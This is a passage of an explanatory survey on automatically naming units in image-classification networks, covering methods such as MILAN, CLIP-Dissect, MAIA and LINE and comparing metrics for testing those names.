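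Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their formulas. They judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Even for meaningful units, the formula could be misleading. About a third of them had formulas whose words had no obvious connection. One such unit, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", detects vertical rails, for which the vocabulary has no label.

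*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes an improved search that first estimates the IoU of each new formula. It then calculates exact scores from the highest estimate down, stopping when the remaining estimates are too low to matter. This makes the best-fitting formula easier to find, but it doesn't supply missing words or prevent a formula from fitting noise.

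### Descriptions in free text

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Evan Hernandez and colleagues replaced the fixed vocabulary with short written descriptions of each unit. Their program, MILAN, generates these descriptions and was trained on more than 50,000 written by people. According to *DeViL* (2023), the human descriptions described the 15 images that most activated each unit, masked to show only the regions where the unit was active.

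A program trained this way could easily choose vague phrases that fit almost any set of images. MILAN counters this with a formula that *MAMI* (2024) sets out. For a unit's top images E, it chooses the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The second term lowers the score of descriptions that are common for all units. As an invented example, suppose "animals" has a probability of 20% for these images and 10% in general, while "spotted dogs" has a probability of 5% for these images and 0.1% in general. MILAN would choose "spotted dogs", even though "animals" is more likely, because "spotted dogs" is 50 times as likely for these images as in general and "animals" is only twice as likely.

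MILAN still depends on which units people had described. In examples from *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), its descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too general or wrong. A version trained only on units from scene networks did poorly on ImageNet concepts such as spiders. Oikarinen and Weng judged these examples themselves and were presenting a competing method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

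### CLIP-Dissect step by step

CLIP-Dissect names units using CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, so it needs no labelled regions or human descriptions of units. CLIP turns each image or phrase into a list of numbers, and an image and a phrase that fits it get similar lists. The method takes the network under study, any collection of images, and any list of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

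1. Use CLIP to measure how well every word fits every image.
2. Run the images through the network and record the unit's average activation on each.
3. Compare the two sets of numbers, and name the unit after the word that best matches its activations.

The third step uses a score similar to MILAN's. For a word t, it is

score(t) = Σ log(1 + qᵢ (p(t | xᵢ) − 1)) − log p(t)

Here p(t | xᵢ) is the probability that CLIP gives the word for image i, and p(t) measures how well the word fits the top images of the layer's units in general. The weight qᵢ is the assumed probability that image i shows what the unit detects. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for all others. Because every weight is below 1, one image that doesn't fit can't rule out a word. If p(t | xᵢ) is zero for the hundredth image, the score drops by about 3.5 instead of falling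 to negative infinity.

The choice of score strongly affects accuracy. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the output layer of a ResNet-50, where each unit's correct name is known. With the 1,000 class names as candidates, it named 95% of the units correctly. When they replaced the score with cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers match, accuracy fell to 15.9%.

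CLIP-Dissect also did better than Network Dissection on 267 output units of a scene network whose class names were all in Broden. It named 58% of them correctly without using Broden's labels, while Network Dissection named 44% correctly. CLIP-Dissect took less than four minutes for five layers of ResNet-50. On the same hardware, MILAN took 55 minutes, Network Dissection more than four hours, and the search for formulas well over 14 hours.

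Output units are an easy case because each stands for a single thing that has a name. When Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 randomly chosen units, they judged the description a good match for 65.5% of them. The method also ignores where in the image a unit is active, and its accuracy is limited by how well CLIP represents the images and words.

### Letting a language model run experiments

All these methods base a unit's name on a fixed set of observations. In 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, in which a language model that can also process images designs further experiments on a unit. *AnyBottle* (2026) instructs a MAIA agent to write short programs that can retrieve the unit's top images, generate new images from text, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation on the results. The agent revises its hypothesis after each experiment and has to give a final description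 after 25 rounds.

This lets the agent test explanations that fit the top images equally well. If a unit responds most strongly to skiers on snowy slopes, the agent can generate a snowy street without skiers, or edit the skiers out of a photograph. If the activation stays high, snow is the better explanation. But a generated image may also differ in ways the agent didn't ask for, so it gives less control than a drawn curve.

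*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA so that the agent can reuse the results of earlier experiments. Reliability has been a problem. When Oikarinen and colleagues named 100 units of a ResNet-50 and 100 units of a vision transformer, roughly 10 and 20 units, respectively, received no description the first time. Including repeat runs for those units, the work cost about $65 for the ResNet-50 and $116 for the vision transformer. The open models they tried instead often wrote programs that didn't run or lost track of the images. *AnyBottle* has since adapted the instructions for smaller models that researchers can run themselves.

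*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A small language model is given a list of concepts with the unit's average response to each, and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of the new concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes its score. After ten rounds, the model also proposes a broader concept that covers the three highest-scoring ones. For one unit, the list began with names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop produced "weightlifting". On average, the language model supplied the final name for a quarter of the units. The rest kept one of the ImageNet class names that the loop started from.

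### Describing the whole range of activations

Most naming methods use only a unit's strongest responses. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect on the network comes from these responses. They ablated the units of a ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded the effect on accuracy and classification error for each image in ImageNet's validation set.

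| Images that activate the unit most | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

MILAN's 15 images therefore account for about a four-hundredth of the average unit's measured effect on predictions. The measure adds up effects whether they help or harm the prediction, so many small, meaningless changes could make strong responses look less important than they are, but the difference is still too large to ignore.

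Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(concept 1) + w₂ · P(concept 2) + …

Each P is the probability that the concept appears in the image. It comes either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that estimates a separate probability for each concept. The method adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops sooner if another would improve the prediction too little. It learns the weights from 70% of the images, uses 10% for tuning and keeps 20% for testing.

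For unit 136 in the network's last block, such a description shows that the unit responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that look only at the top images miss the weaker response to animals.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* divides a unit's activations into five ranges, each with its own formula. Together, the formulas can contain 15 concepts, which makes them hard to read. In the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, they predicted activations less well than weighted sums of far fewer concepts. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a unit several separate descriptions, but its tests were on language models.

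### Three ways to test a name

A unit's name implies a prediction about which images will activate it. One test, called simulation, checks this prediction on new images. People or a model judge whether each image contains the named concept, and the score is the correlation between their answers and the unit's activations.

Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that having three human raters check one name against the whole ImageNet validation set would cost about $600. They reduced this to $0.72 by showing two raters 90 images, chosen mainly from those likely to affect the correlation most. To avoid bias, they gave each image less weight the more likely it was to be chosen. They also allowed for the raters' error rate when combining answers.

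A second test generates images from the name and measures whether they activate the unit more than ordinary images do. *CoSy* (2024) is a benchmark that uses this test. It can test any name that an image generator can illustrate, including names with no labelled photographs.

Researchers can also test a naming method on units whose function they already know, usually those in the output layer. This is the only one of these tests with a correct answer to compare against, and CLIP-Dissect's 95% score comes from it.

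### Why precision or hit rate alone accepts wrong names

A small example from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows how the choice of measure can make a wrong name look right. Suppose a unit responds to pets and nothing else. The test collection has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat. In the terms used here, the possible names score as follows:

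| Name | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and hit rate can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turned this idea into two checks for 18 measures. One randomly removes half the labels of a unit's correct concept, to imitate a name that is too narrow. The other randomly adds labels until there are twice as many, to imitate a name that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows the percentage of units for which each measure's score fell, averaged over tests on vision and language models.

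| Measure | Score fell with half the labels | Score fell with twice the labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Balanced accuracy of the unit as a detector | 64.2% | 99.5% | No |
| AUC of the unit as a detector | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

Cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and hit rate) and AUPRC (precision averaged over thresholds) also passed. The airplane unit in VGG-16 had scored 85.6% on balanced accuracy.

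AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without the concept, with ties counting as half. It fails because most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is equally active on 100 pictures of pets, half of them dogs, and inactive on 9,900 pictures of other things. The name "dog" has an IoU of only 0.5, but its AUC is about 0.997 because the 50 other pets are a tiny share of the pictures without dogs.

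These checks can rule out a measure but can't show that it is sufficient, so *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also tested whether measures rank correct names above wrong ones for units of known function. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores close to 0, correlation scored highest at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for precision. Cosine similarity scored nearly as high as correlation, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Results also depend on how images are chosen. Correlation failed the check for overly broad names when half the images were among those that activated the unit most strongly.

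### How the methods compare

Oikarinen and colleagues used correlation to compare naming methods on the late layers of two ImageNet networks. The methods included INVERT, which chooses the dataset label with the highest AUC, and Describe-and-Dissect, in which one model describes parts of the top images and a language model summarizes the descriptions. Every method was limited to one concept or description per unit.

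| Method | ResNet-50, judged by SigLIP | Vision transformer, judged by SigLIP | Both networks, judged with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.02 | Not tested |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.03 | Not tested |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Linear explanation with SigLIP | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

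The linear explanations did best even when limited to one concept. SigLIP helped choose these explanations and also contributed to the scores, which could have favoured them, but they also came first on both networks when scored on human answers alone. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the method's results to its fitting the whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect sometimes gave very accurate descriptions, but their quality varied more, and they tended to describe only the strongest responses.

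A correlation of 0.19 means the name accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Even a correct name would have a correlation below 1, because raters make errors and a yes-or-no label can't capture differences in strength. Allowing several concepts raised the correlation, measured with SigLIP, to 0.38 for the ResNet-50 and 0.35 for the transformer, which is still only about 12% to 14% of the variation.

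Oikarinen and Weng also ran a harder test in which they replaced a unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's errors changed. A perfect prediction would score 1, and always predicting the unit's average would score 0. Linear explanations averaged 0.07, while Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect averaged about 0.02 or less.

Results look far better on CoSy, where Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.95 for LINE over six networks, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. Yet the correlation between a unit's activations and how well its LINE name fits each image averaged only 0.047. Both results can hold because images generated from a name can reliably activate a unit even when the name covers only a small part of what the unit responds to. The correlation is lower than in the other study partly because it was calculated differently. CLIP-Dissect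 averaged 0.033 on the ResNet-50 in this study and 0.19 in the other, so these correlations are useful only for comparing methods within a study.

LINE and CoSy also used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods, and its correlation hardly changed. Some of LINE's advantage on CoSy therefore comes from the shared generator.

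### What is routine and what still fails

Researchers can now name every unit in a large network within minutes, using ordinary words and unlabelled images. They can also test the names on new images with little effort, at least for late layers and everyday concepts. The main comparison covered only late layers of ImageNet networks, and Network Dissection might do better on early layers or scene networks, which suit its vocabulary.

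Zaigrajew and colleagues tested some of LINE's names by editing the named object out of photographs and keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. But the editing program sometimes left the object in place or introduced visible flaws, which made it unclear whether the name or the edit was at fault.

LINE's search can also settle on one of the things a polysemantic unit responds to and miss the others. It fails when the generator can't depict a concept, as with the abstract phrase "weighted axis", and it may not work in fields such as medical or satellite imaging, where good generators may not exist. Names in such fields are also hard to test with crowd workers. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that people without specialist knowledge may favour simple descriptions over more complex ones that require it.
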